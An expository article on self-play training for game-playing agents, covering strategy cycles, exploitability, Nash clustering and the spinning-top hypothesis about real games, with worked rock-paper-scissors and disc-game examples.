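# Self-play training: strategy cycles, populations of opponents, and the gaps they leave

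## What is self-play, and what is it meant to find?

Self-play trains a computer program to play a game by having it play against itself. The program, or agent, starts out playing poorly or even randomly. It then plays against copies of itself or earlier saved versions, and changes its play based on the results. The idea goes back to the 1950s and has since produced programs that play chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go better than any human.

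Self-play is a method in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the consequences of its actions rather than from examples of correct ones. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) sets out the basic scheme. The agent observes a state, such as a board position, takes an action, and receives a reward, a number that measures how good the outcome was. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. Today the policy is usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability, and training adjusts the network to raise the average reward. In a board game, the reward usually comes only at the end, so the learning algorithm has to determine which of fifty or sixty moves contributed to it.

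In a two-player game, the result of a move also depends on the opponent's policy. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that fixing this policy turns the game into a single-agent problem, which standard algorithms can handle. But then the agent learns to beat that one opponent, which somebody has to supply. Self-play instead uses copies of the learner as opponents.

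### The loop

In the simplest form the agent trains only against its latest version. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, call this vanilla self-play; another name is naive self-play. It repeats four steps:

1. The current policy plays a batch of games against a copy of itself, so that one network chooses the moves for both sides.
2. The rules of the game score each result, for instance +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
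3. A learning algorithm updates the policy, making choices that led to wins more likely and choices that led to losses less likely.
4. The updated policy takes the old copy's place as opponent, and the next batch begins.

Self-play systems differ most in how they update. TD-Gammon, Tesauro's backgammon program, used a network that estimated the outcome from any position. After each move, the algorithm shifted earlier estimates towards the newest one, and at the end of the game it shifted them towards the actual result, so a win or loss also changed the estimates for the positions that had led to it. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a DeepMind program whose network outputs a probability for each move and a predicted result. A look-ahead search uses both to choose moves. Training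 then shifts the probabilities towards the search's choices and the predicted result towards the game's actual result.

The loop can work with much cruder updates. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair started with a "champion" network whose weights, about 4,000 of them, were all zero. They made small random changes to it to produce challengers, and moved the champion towards a challenger that beat it. This produced a competitive backgammon player without a reinforcement learning algorithm.

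Designers of self-play systems must also choose when to replace the opponent. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, generated its games with the best player so far, and a new player replaced it only after winning 55% of their games. Silver and colleagues dropped this test for AlphaZero and always used the latest parameters.

One advantage of self-play is that the opponent is always about as strong as the learner. A beginner who plays only against a master loses every game and learns almost nothing about which moves were less bad. A learner that plays a copy of itself wins about half the games that aren't drawn, at every stage of training. Self-play also removes the need to collect expert games, which are scarce for many tasks and contain the experts' mistakes.

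### From checkers to AlphaZero

An early example is a checkers program written at IBM, which Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported had learned to play better than its author after 8 or 10 hours of machine play. He gave it the rules, a sense of direction, and a list of board features that might matter, but not their weights or even their correct signs. Self-play was one of several modes, and Samuel found it especially good in the early stages of learning. In one set-up he split the program into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its scoring of positions after every move, while Beta kept its scoring fixed for the whole game. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's scoring. Samuel later required Alpha to win a majority of games first, so that one lucky game could not decide the handover. AlphaGo Zero used a similar test almost sixty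 years later. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel conceded that the checkers program still could not outplay masters.

TD-Gammon got much further. A network that started with random weights and took only the raw board as input reached a strong intermediate level after training on 200,000 games against itself. This made it about equal to Neurogammon, an earlier program that Tesauro had trained on expert games. Adding Neurogammon's hand-made features brought TD-Gammon close to the best humans, so the strongest version used human knowledge even though it didn't train on human games. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. TD-Gammon also changed how humans play. For thirty years experts had answered certain opening rolls with a move called slotting, but slotting almost disappeared from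 tournaments after the program's analysis favoured another move.

Tesauro noted that backgammon's dice push the agent into varied positions. He warned that without dice, two copies may keep to a narrow part of the game and settle on "some horrible strategy" that looks fine only because neither copy ever leaves that part. As a remedy, he suggested random starting positions or randomised moves, and AlphaZero does add noise to its move probabilities during training.

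Computers took longest to master Go. Plaat (2020) recalls in *Learning to Play* that experts expected grandmaster play by computers to be at least ten years away when AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. AlphaZero, starting from random play and knowing only the rules, surpassed that version of AlphaGo after 8 hours of training. It took 4 hours to surpass Stockfish, then a world-champion chess program, and less than 2 to surpass Elmo, its counterpart in shogi. These times are a little misleading because 5,000 specialised processors were generating games in parallel. Still, AlphaZero won its 100-game matches by wide margins, losing no games to Stockfish and eight to Elmo.

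### What counts as good play

An agent's score in self-play cannot show whether training is going well, because any policy, however good or bad, averages zero against an exact copy of itself when the two swap seats half the time. Researchers therefore use a standard of good play from game theory that does not depend on one particular opponent.

A payoff matrix lists what a player gets for each combination of choices. In a zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss, so with two players a single number per cell is enough. These are the payoffs to the row player in rock-paper-scissors:

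| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Chess fits the same format in principle, with a row for every complete plan of play. A player with a pure strategy always picks the same row, while a player with a mixed strategy picks rows at random with fixed probabilities. A best response to an opponent is a strategy that scores highest against that opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the only equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move with probability one third. The value of the game is the average payoff at equilibrium, which is 0 here.

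Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of that standard. In the notation below, u(π, σ) is the average payoff of policy π against opponent σ, and v is the value of the game for the player using π:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = v - \min_{\sigma} u(\pi, \sigma)$$

In words, it is the value of the game minus what the policy earns against its worst-case opponent. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines the same quantity from the other side of the table, as the opponent's best-response payoff minus the opponent's own game value. For rock-paper-scissors a few sums are enough. The middle columns give the opponent's average gain per game:

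| Policy (rock, paper, scissors) | Against always rock | Against always paper | Against always scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the time, against rock, and loses a fifth of the time, against scissors, for a gain of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. An opponent who mixes moves can't gain more, because the result is an average of the three columns.

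The same row shows why ordinary test matches can mislead. The uneven mixture wins on average against always-rock and always-scissors, while the uniform policy breaks even against every opponent. A tester who used only those two opponents would rank the uneven mixture higher, even though it is exploitable. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) explains that it measures exploitability because scores against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents that merely exploit those opponents' quirks.

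Papers calculate exploitability differently. Timbers and colleagues define it as the average of the players' shortfalls, and the 2026 paper also averages them. If one player always plays rock and the other plays the uniform policy, the shortfalls are 1 and 0, so the pair's exploitability is 0.5.

Calculating this measure exactly requires going through the whole game tree, which Timbers and colleagues describe as barely feasible for a limited form of two-player poker with about 10^14 decision points and out of reach for Go, with about 10^170. The measure is also a poor guide to how hard a weakness is to find. A strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable.

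### Hidden information and the need to randomise

In a game of perfect information, such as chess or Go, players move one at a time and everyone sees the whole position and its history. All other games have imperfect information. Poker does because players hold private cards, and rock-paper-scissors does because each player chooses before seeing the other's choice.

Hidden information and simultaneous moves affect what self-play has to find. In a finite two-player zero-sum game with perfect information, some deterministic policy is always optimal. The best move in a chess position stays the best even if the opponent expects it. In poker, however, a player who bets only with strong cards reveals them by betting, and the opponent can fold every time. The player also needs to bet some weak hands, often enough that a bet no longer reveals the hand. Simultaneous moves can also make randomizing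 necessary. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, note that players of Diplomacy, a board game of conquest in which everyone's orders take effect at once, typically have to randomize their actions to avoid being predictable.

A best response, though, never needs to randomise, because once the opponent's policy is fixed, some single choice does at least as well as any mixture. Always playing paper is the best response to the mixture (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), but it has an exploitability of 1. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) makes the same point about Diplomacy, a far larger game, where an exact best response would be deterministic and highly exploitable. An agent can therefore get very good at responding to its current opponent without getting any closer to equilibrium.

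### What an equilibrium guarantees

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy secures the value of the game, which is the most a player can guarantee against a worst-case opponent. The player gets at least that much on average against anybody, including an opponent who has studied the policy in full. If the game has several equilibria, it doesn't matter which one each player learned, because they all secure the same value. Equilibrium is therefore a sensible goal for an agent trained only against itself. But it is a defensive goal, and an equilibrium policy can fail to exploit a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the uniform policy only breaks even on average against a player who always chooses rock, even though always choosing paper would win every round.

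The guarantee is weaker when players share interests. Suppose two drivers each choose a side of the road, and both score 1 if they choose the same side and 0 if they do not. It is an equilibrium for both to keep left, and also for both to keep right. An agent that learned to keep left by playing with copies of itself scores 1 with every copy but 0 with a partner that learned to keep right. An equilibrium may also be a poor outcome for the players who reach it. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Zhang and colleagues use, two suspects who both confess serve 7 years each. Neither can do better by changing their choice alone, but they would have served only 2 years each if both had lied.

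Self-play can fail in games with more than two players, even when they are zero-sum. An equilibrium guarantees only that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. A player can still do badly if two opponents change together, or if the other players are playing a different equilibrium. Bakhtin and colleagues trained agents for Diplomacy entirely by self-play, under nearly the same rules for two players and for seven. The two-player agent was superhuman. In the seven-player game, a single agent built on human data did extremely badly among six copies of the self-play agent, but a single self-play agent also underperformed among six agents built on human data. The researchers take this as evidence of several incompatible equilibria. That is plausible, but in a game this large it is hard to confirm that the self-play agent had reached an equilibrium at all. The problem also isn't universal,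 since similar methods play six-player poker well without any guarantee that they will.

Low exploitability also stops being a sign of strength in such games. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* describes agents that all play moves fixed in advance and unite against any player who deviates. No player gains by deviating, so the agents look unexploitable, but they may still be bad at Diplomacy.

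Naive self-play trains each new policy only to beat the one before. It does not aim directly at equilibrium, even in two-player zero-sum games, where equilibrium is clearly the right target. AlphaGo Zero's 55% test compared each new player only with the current best, and Samuel's Alpha had to beat only Beta. Treating a series of such wins as progress assumes that the game is transitive, meaning that if version 3 beats version 2, and version 2 beat version 1, then version 3 also beats version 1. All policies would then stand in a single ranking, and every win would be a step up it. Naive self-play relies on this assumption every time it replaces a policy, but even rock-paper-scissors violates it.

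## Why can an agent beat its latest self and still not get stronger?

Rock-paper-scissors is purely cyclic, but most games also involve differences in skill, so a beginner loses to a master whatever style either plays. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) showed how to separate the cycles from the skill differences mathematically, which explains when an agent's win over its previous version counts as progress.

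### Splitting a game in two

Balduzzi and colleagues treat each agent as a point in a space of parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. A payoff function φ takes two agents, v and w, and returns a number that is positive if v tends to win and negative if v tends to lose. One possible choice is the probability that v beats w, minus one half. Both players have the same options, so swapping the agents only flips the sign, a property called antisymmetry:

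$$\phi(v, w) = -\phi(w, v)$$

A game is transitive, in their sense, if every agent has a rating f and the payoff is the difference between the two ratings:

$$\phi(v, w) = f(v) - f(w)$$

A game is cyclic if every agent averages zero against the set W of all agents, so that wins against some always come with losses against others:

$$\int_W \phi(v, w)\, dw = 0 \quad \text{for every } v$$

Their theorem is that every game of this kind is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. To find the two parts, take each agent's average payoff against all agents as its rating, and subtract the difference in ratings from the payoff:

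$$f(v) = \int_W \phi(v, w)\, dw, \qquad c(v, w) = \phi(v, w) - \big(f(v) - f(w)\big)$$

The remainder c is cyclic. Averaging it over all w leaves f(v) − f(v) plus the average of all ratings, which is zero because one agent's gain is always another's loss. The two parts are also orthogonal: multiply them together for each pair of agents, average over all pairs, and the result is zero. (The product printed in the paper's appendix is zero for any two antisymmetric games, so it proves nothing, but the argument works with the ordinary one.)

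The split between transitive and cyclic parts depends on which agents are in the set. Adding a second copy of scissors to rock-paper-scissors raises rock's average payoff from 0 to 1/4 and lowers paper's from 0 to −1/4. This gives a purely cyclic game a transitive part, although the rules haven't changed.

### When any opponent will do

In a transitive game, an agent's payoff is its own rating minus its opponent's, so a change that helps it against one opponent helps it equally against all of them. Training against a single fixed opponent, even a very weak one, therefore leads to the best agent, and self-play is unnecessary.

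Win rates don't work like this, because they can't rise above 100%. The Elo model, which underlies chess ratings, turns a rating difference into a win probability P with an S-shaped curve:

$$P(v \text{ beats } w) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (f(v) - f(w))}}$$

Here α is a positive constant. There is still a single ranking, but the effect of a small improvement on the win rate depends on the slope of the curve, αP(1 − P). Between equal players the slope is 0.25α. At a win rate of 99% it is about 25 times smaller, and at 99.9% about 250 times smaller. A learner therefore gains almost nothing from one-sided games, while self-play keeps P near one half, where the curve is steepest. The direction of improvement is also the same against every opponent, so in such a game beating the latest version is progress.

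Elo's model also shows that Balduzzi and colleagues define transitive more strictly than everyday usage does, since their definition fixes the size of each win as well as the winner. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 80% of the time, for a payoff of 0.3 (the win probability minus one half). The average payoffs, counting a zero for each agent against itself, are 0.2 for A, 0 for B and −0.2 for C. If these averages are the ratings, A should beat B by 0.2, B should beat C by 0.2, and A should beat C by 0.4. Subtracting these predictions from the actual payoffs leaves A ahead of B by 0.1, B ahead of C by 0.1, and C ahead of A by 0.1. This remainder is a small rock-paper-scissors pattern, even though the game itself has no cycle.

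*On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) therefore distinguishes transitive games from additive ones, where ratings also predict the size of each win. When a game is transitive but not additive, Elo can even rank players in the wrong order. In a four-player example from *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023), the players have a clear order, but Elo rates the third above the second, even though the second beats the third. A non-zero cyclic part is thus weak evidence of real cycles, and a researcher has to look for loops in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

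### The disc game

The disc game of Balduzzi and colleagues has no transitive part. An agent is a point in a disc, here of radius 1, and the payoff is

$$\phi(v, w) = v_1 w_2 - v_2 w_1$$

This equals the product of the two agents' distances from the centre and the sine of the anticlockwise angle from v to w. An agent beats every agent less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. The best response to any agent away from the centre is on the rim, a quarter turn clockwise from that agent.

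Start at (1, 0) and replace the agent with its best response each time. The run goes to (0, −1), (−1, 0) and (0, 1). These are the payoffs to the row agent:

| | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st: (1, 0) | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2nd: (0, −1) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 3rd: (−1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 4th: (0, 1) | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each agent beats the previous one by the largest possible margin, but the fourth loses to the first by that same margin. The fifth agent is (1, 0), the same as the first.

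The centre is the equilibrium, since it draws with everyone, and an agent's exploitability is its distance from the centre. All four agents are therefore as exploitable as an agent can be. A single training step can even increase exploitability. An agent at (0.1, 0) has an exploitability of 0.1. Its best response, (0, −1), beats it by only 0.1 but has an exploitability of 1. Learners that take small gradient steps instead of jumping to a best response also circle the centre.

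The four agents from the run are still useful together. A player who picks one of them at random for each game breaks even against every opponent, just as the centre does. Naive self-play loses this mixture because it keeps only the latest agent.

Balduzzi and colleagues saw a similar effect in Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players each divide 10 coins among 3 areas. The player with more coins in an area wins it, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. Every division loses to some other, as 4-3-3 does to 5-4-1. They compared self-play with three methods that keep a population of agents, including their own, rectified Nash response. Self-play did worst when judged by its final agent, both in Blotto and in a continuous variant, differentiable Lotto. When they counted every agent from the self-play run as a population, it still came last in Lotto, by a smaller margin, but slightly outperformed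 two of the three other methods in Blotto. Part of this gain is automatic, because their measure lets each side choose its best mixture of agents, so adding agents can never lower a population's score. Still, the result suggests that earlier agents in the Blotto run had useful strategies that the final agent lacked.

Blotto is an extreme case, chosen because it is highly non-transitive. Simultaneous moves and hidden information often create cycles, but researchers have also measured cycles in Go, chess and xiangqi (Chinese chess).

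### Cycling and forgetting

An agent can lose to an old opponent because of the game or because of how it learns. The disc game itself forces such losses. An agent needs a negative second coordinate to beat (1, 0) and a positive one to beat (−1, 0), so no agent beats both. Even a learner with a perfect memory would go round in the same circle, which is called cycling.

Forgetting results from how the agent learns. Suppose early opponents in a game like chess always use one opening and later opponents never do. A single policy could play well against both groups, because the positions are different. But once opponents drop the opening, training no longer rewards the right reply to it. A neural network uses the same weights for many positions, so updates made for other openings gradually overwrite that reply. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which describes a program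 called OpenAI Five that plays the team video game Dota 2, raises a similar concern. It calls the problem "strategy collapse", in which an agent needs only a few strategies to beat its immediate past version and forgets how to play against a wide variety of opponents.

A table of checkpoints, saved copies of the policy played against one another, can help to tell the two apart. Here is how checkpoint 8 might do against its predecessors:

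| | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | win | win | win | win | win | win | win |
| Cycling (disc game) | win | draw | loss | draw | win | draw | loss |
| Forgetting (invented example) | win | win | win | win | win | loss | loss |

In the full table, with a row for each checkpoint, cycling appears as diagonal bands because every checkpoint beats its recent predecessors, loses to somewhat older ones and beats still older ones. Forgetting looks more like a single column in which wins turn into losses. For example, checkpoints 3, 4 and 5 may all beat checkpoint 1, but checkpoint 6 and later ones lose to it, even as results against other opponents keep improving.

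The table alone doesn't show whether the game's rules produce cycles. Suppose checkpoint 8 has forgotten how to beat checkpoint 1, while checkpoint 5 beats 1 and loses to 8. The three form a loop, even though the rules may not require one. Balduzzi and colleagues' framework treats this loop as part of the game, because their payoff function describes the agents' networks together with the rules. A table may also be missing part of a cycle. If every checkpoint plays either rock or paper, paper looks better because no checkpoint plays scissors.

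A more direct test is to train one policy against the old and current opponents together. If it learns to beat both, the agent lost to the old opponent because it had forgotten how to beat it. Failure is harder to interpret, since the network may be too small or the training too short.

*Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) reports a likely case of forgetting in wind-farm controllers trained against adversaries that disturb their sensors. One controller from the ninth round of training had effectively forgotten how to operate in a clean environment. A clean environment doesn't adapt to the controller, so a counter-strategy can't explain the loss, but a trade-off between robustness and normal performance might contribute.

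Many authors merge cycling and forgetting. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) reports "cyclic catastrophic forgetting" when agents learn a form of rock-paper-scissors by naive self-play, and Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, describes cyclic behaviour in which agents forget. But an agent that always makes the same move in rock-paper-scissors would have to learn to mix its moves. Better memory wouldn't help it, because no single move beats both rock and scissors.

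### Cycles in coevolution research

Researchers in evolutionary computation were studying these problems well before deep networks learned by self-play. Their programs score a population of candidate solutions, make randomly mutated copies of the best ones, and repeat. In competitive coevolution, the scores come from contests with other evolving candidates.

A score against current opponents is weak evidence of progress, because the opponents change too. Researchers call this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay where she is. The biologist van Valen used the image in 1973 for species whose competitors keep cancelling out their advantages. *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2004) explains that scores against current opponents look much the same whether two populations are improving, cycling or drifting at random.

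Cliff and Miller, who evolved pursuers and evaders, proposed a remedy in 1995. They played the best individual of each generation against the best opponents from all earlier generations, which gives a table like the checkpoint tables above. They expected progress to appear as smooth shading and cycling as diagonal bands, but none of the 22 tables that Cartlidge and Bullock found in the literature had regular bands. Eight showed progress, four showed no progress, and ten had an irregular tartan pattern.

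Cartlidge and Bullock evolved players of rock-paper-scissors to find out what the tartan pattern meant. In the first experiment, each player consisted of three probabilities, one per move. Two populations of 20 cycled about once every 40 generations, and the bands appeared. In the next, the players were small state machines that chose moves based on the opponent's earlier ones, and a single mutation could change a player's behaviour drastically. The populations still cycled, but irregularly, and the table showed the tartan pattern. The pattern also appeared when they switched off selection, so that the populations only drifted.

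They show one representative run of each experiment, but that is enough to establish that a tartan table doesn't prove cycling. This casts some doubt on older evidence for cycling. Simione and Nolfi (2019) say the most common outcome of coevolution experiments is a limit cycle, in which populations repeatedly abandon and rediscover similar strategies. One study they cite, Nolfi and Floreano (1998), had read a tartan pattern as support for cycling.

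Coevolution can also stall when one side gets too far ahead, which researchers call disengagement. In generation 48 of the state-machine run, every member of one population played rock and every member of the other played scissors. All the losers did equally badly, much as players do at the flat end of Elo's curve, so selection could not favor any of them until a mutation produced paper or rock.

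In *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, Watson and Pollack (2001) reduced the problem to three games played with numbers. Because each player is one or more numbers, an observer can compare how well it does against opponents with an outside measure of its quality. Funes and Pujals give the rule of the intransitive game in *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*. Each player is a pair (x, y), and higher numbers are better. Two players compare only the coordinate where they are closer, and the higher number wins.

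This rule produces a loop: (0, 0) beats (−1, 2) on x, (−1, 2) beats (2, 1) on y, and (2, 1) beats (0, 0) on y. A run that starts at (2, 1) can therefore move to (−1, 2) and then to (0, 0), winning at every step, while the sum of the two numbers falls from 3 to 1 to 0. Watson and Pollack found that such intransitivity leads to oscillation, and that coevolution can also oscillate and fail merely because strategies have several dimensions, or because performance against opponents differs from performance on the outside measure.

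Loops in a game don't always stop progress, however. Funes and Pujals later analysed a simple learner that mutates its current player at random and keeps the mutant if it wins, much like the method Pollack and Blair used for backgammon. They proved that in a broad class of number games, this learner drifts in the direction of the average winning mutation. In Watson and Pollack's intransitive game, half of the winning mutations raise both numbers, while the other half raise one and lower the other by more. The average winning mutation still raises both, so the learner improves at a steady speed on average despite the loops. It wanders aimlessly only when the winning mutations cancel out exactly, and larger populations don't fix this. In a deceptive game, where the average winning mutation is a losing move, the learner gets steadily worse against its own ancestors even though each new player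 beats the one it replaces.

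## How non-transitive are real games?

How much trouble cycles cause a learner depends on how common they are and where they occur. Cycles among beginners matter little to a program that is already past that level, but cycles among the strongest players could keep it from ever settling. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) hypothesized that the games people play for enjoyment are shaped like a spinning top, where height is a strategy's overall strength and width is the amount of cycling at that strength. The top is narrow at the bottom, wide in the middle and narrow again at the tip.

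"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" represents a game's strategies as a spinning top, with skill as its height and the variety of styles that counter one another as its width. It argues that people enjoy a game if practice makes them better at it and if it allows several such styles. For example, a chess opening may work well against some replies and badly against others. Style decides fewer games among the strongest players, where skill matters more. The bottom of the top is narrow because very few strategies lose to every other one.

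### A proof that long cycles exist

The proof concerns the middle of the top. It shows that games such as Go contain enormously long cycles, because two players can use their early moves as a code:

1. Choose any table of wins, draws and losses for N strategies, and number the strategies.
2. Each strategy spends its first moves spelling out its own number.
3. Each player reads the opponent's number from the opponent's moves.
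4. Both look up the result for that pair in the table, and play out a prearranged sequence of moves that leads to it. The player who is supposed to lose cooperates.

This works only if either player can still win once the signalling is over. Czarnecki and colleagues therefore call a game n-bit communicative if each player can send the other n bits before either a win or a loss becomes impossible. A player can encode 2^n different numbers with n bits, so for any table of results between 2^n strategies, the game contains strategies that produce those results. In one such table, each strategy beats all lower-numbered ones, except that the last loses to the first, which makes a cycle through all 2^n strategies.

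A player who picks one of k moves sends log₂ k bits. Rock-paper-scissors allows 0 bits, since the first move ends the game. For tic-tac-toe, a search of the whole game tree gives 5.58 bits, which the researchers convert to 47 strategies. (The true number is probably 48. It has to be a product of whole numbers of moves, and log₂ 48 is 5.585.)

Go has too many positions for such a search, but a construction gives a lower bound on the length of its longest cycle. The players leave the centre of the board empty and fill 180 points each, on opposite sides. Each player can encode log₂(180!) bits, about 1,094, in the order they fill those points, and the paper rounds this down to 1,000. Black then either wins by playing in the centre or loses by resigning, according to the table of which strategy beats which. Go therefore has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, a number with 302 digits.

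These strategies are contrived and very weak. They fill half the board in a coded order, and some then resign on cue. A player who simply tried to win would probably beat them. Czarnecki and colleagues accept that people are unlikely to play like this and that the theorem doesn't prove their hypothesis. The theorem holds for every table, including one with a strict ranking and no cycles, so it can't be used to infer how cycling varies with strength.

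They also repeated the tic-tac-toe calculation for players who look a fixed number of moves ahead. The guaranteed cycle length fell rapidly as players looked further ahead, as the hypothesis predicts. That length is only a lower bound, so there may be longer cycles that the code doesn't find.

### Nash clustering

To look for the top in real results, the researchers needed a way to measure its height and width. The ideal case is a layered game, in which every strategy in a layer beats every strategy in the layers below, so that cycles occur only within layers. Real games are less tidy, so they used a looser method called Nash clustering:

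1. Find an equilibrium mixture for the whole payoff table.
2. Put every strategy that the mixture uses into the first cluster.
3. Remove those strategies and repeat with the rest until none are left.

A cluster's place in the order stands for strength, and its size stands for the amount of cycling. In this invented example, rock, paper and scissors are three styles of average strength. The numbers are payoffs to the row player:

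| | Expert | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Novice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rock | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Paper | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Scissors | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Novice | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The expert beats everyone, so the first equilibrium consists only of the expert. Among the other four, the equilibrium is an equal mix of rock, paper and scissors. This mix breaks even against each of the three styles and gains an average of 1/3 of a point per game against the novice, so the three styles form the second cluster and the novice forms the third. The cluster sizes are 1, 3 and 1, which makes a very small spinning top. The novice ranks below rock despite beating it, because the ranking applies to whole clusters.

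Relative population performance compares two groups of strategies, A and B. One player chooses from A and the other from B, and both use their equilibrium mixtures, p and q, for that restricted game. If M is the payoff table with A in the rows and B in the columns, then

$$\text{RPP}(A, B) = p^{\top} M\, q$$

A positive number means A is the stronger group. Suppose A contains rock and paper, and B contains rock and scissors. A's best strategy is to play rock two thirds of the time, which earns 1/3 of a point per game on average against either of B's choices. Balduzzi and colleagues used this measure to compare populations in Colonel Blotto.

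A Nash cluster never scores below zero against a later one, because the mixture that defines it at least breaks even against every strategy still in the table when the cluster is formed. All later clusters come from those strategies.

The clusters also give a theoretical argument for training against a population. Suppose the current agent plays rock, and naive self-play looks for anything that beats it. It could find paper, the expert or the novice, and the novice would be a step down. Only the expert beats rock, paper and scissors. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that, in general, a strategy that beats every member of a complete cluster must belong to a stronger cluster. A learner could therefore keep improving if its opponents always covered a whole cluster near its own level. But nobody knows how large the clusters are in a game the size of Go.

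### Testing the shape with search programs

Even tic-tac-toe has about 10^567 strategies that differ in behaviour, so the researchers had to sample them. They used programs that search ahead through possible moves, and varied the programs' strength by changing how far they searched. For example, they ran one type at depths from 0 to 9 with 50 random seeds at each depth, where the seed determines any move the search leaves open. To include the weakest strategies, they also used programs that searched for ways to lose. This gave 2,000 programs, and removing those with identical results left about 1,000 per game.

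The programs played eight board games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. For the ninth game, the video game StarCraft II, the researchers used the results of 900 agents from the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program. They report the same shape in all nine games. In 3×3 Go, for instance, the clusters were largest at medium strength and shrank quickly among both weaker and stronger programs, although even the strongest programs formed clusters of more than one program.

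At least some of the narrowing probably comes from the sampling. Tic-tac-toe lasts at most nine moves, so a search to depth 9 covers the whole game and the random seed has no effect. All 50 versions play identically, and 49 of them are dropped as duplicates. The same happens to programs that search the whole game for a way to lose. The method therefore samples few of the strongest and weakest strategies and many in the middle, where the seeds make a difference. Tic-tac-toe has many other perfect strategies, but this search doesn't find them.

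Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge a different problem with the StarCraft sample. None of AlphaStar's agents tried to lose, so the sample should have shown only the upper half of the spinning top, but it also showed a narrow bottom. They attribute this to the order of training, in which later agents trained to beat early ones that had never trained to defend themselves.

Cluster size is also an imperfect measure of cycling. When a table has several equilibria, the researchers choose the most evenly spread one, which guarantees a unique answer. But if two strategies beat everyone else and draw with each other, this rule puts both in the first cluster, although they don't form a cycle. The researchers acknowledge that the rule can make the tip of the spinning top look wider than necessary.

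Random results can also enlarge clusters. Czarnecki and colleagues generated games by drawing each strategy's rating from a bell curve and adding random noise to each pairing, which they present as a simple model of a game of skill. These games also looked like spinning tops, because most ratings were near the average, where the noise could form the most loops. A spinning top can therefore appear without any differences in style of play, as long as most of the sampled players are of average strength.

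In one test, the researchers avoided sampling by inventing a short game about the value of a single bit. A player can flip the bit, leave it alone, or end the game by naming its value. With three turns per player there are only 161 strategies, so the researchers could analyse them all. The result again resembled a spinning top, with clusters of up to 40 strategies. The coding argument guarantees only a cycle of four strategies in this game, so its lower bound can be far too low.

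### How large a population has to be

Czarnecki and colleagues then used the payoff tables to test how many opponents a learner needs. They started with a population of the k weakest strategies. At each step they removed the oldest member and added the weakest strategy that beat the current population on average.

In the real games, small populations cycled. Larger ones became stronger but still got stuck in cycles unless they exceeded a critical size, above which they reached the best strategy in almost all cases. In the disc game, which is purely cyclic, no population size stopped the cycling. In a game that followed Elo's formula exactly, a population of one was enough to reach the best strategy.

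The experiment supports the idea that a population has to cover the styles at its own level, but it didn't involve training any agents. A computer picked strategies from a fixed list, always taking the weakest that qualified. The researchers chose this rule partly to offset the sample's bias towards strong strategies. A real learning algorithm may take much larger steps, so we can't infer from the critical sizes how many opponents it would need. Czarnecki and colleagues also suggest that look-ahead search or training on human games lets a program start higher up the spinning top, where fewer opponents are enough.

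### Games that do not fit

In Colonel Blotto with 10 coins and 5 areas, clusters kept growing as strategies got stronger. The areas are interchangeable, so a strong player has to shuffle the same division of coins among them unpredictably, and each arrangement counts as a separate strategy. Kuhn poker, a toy three-card version of poker, showed a similar pattern.

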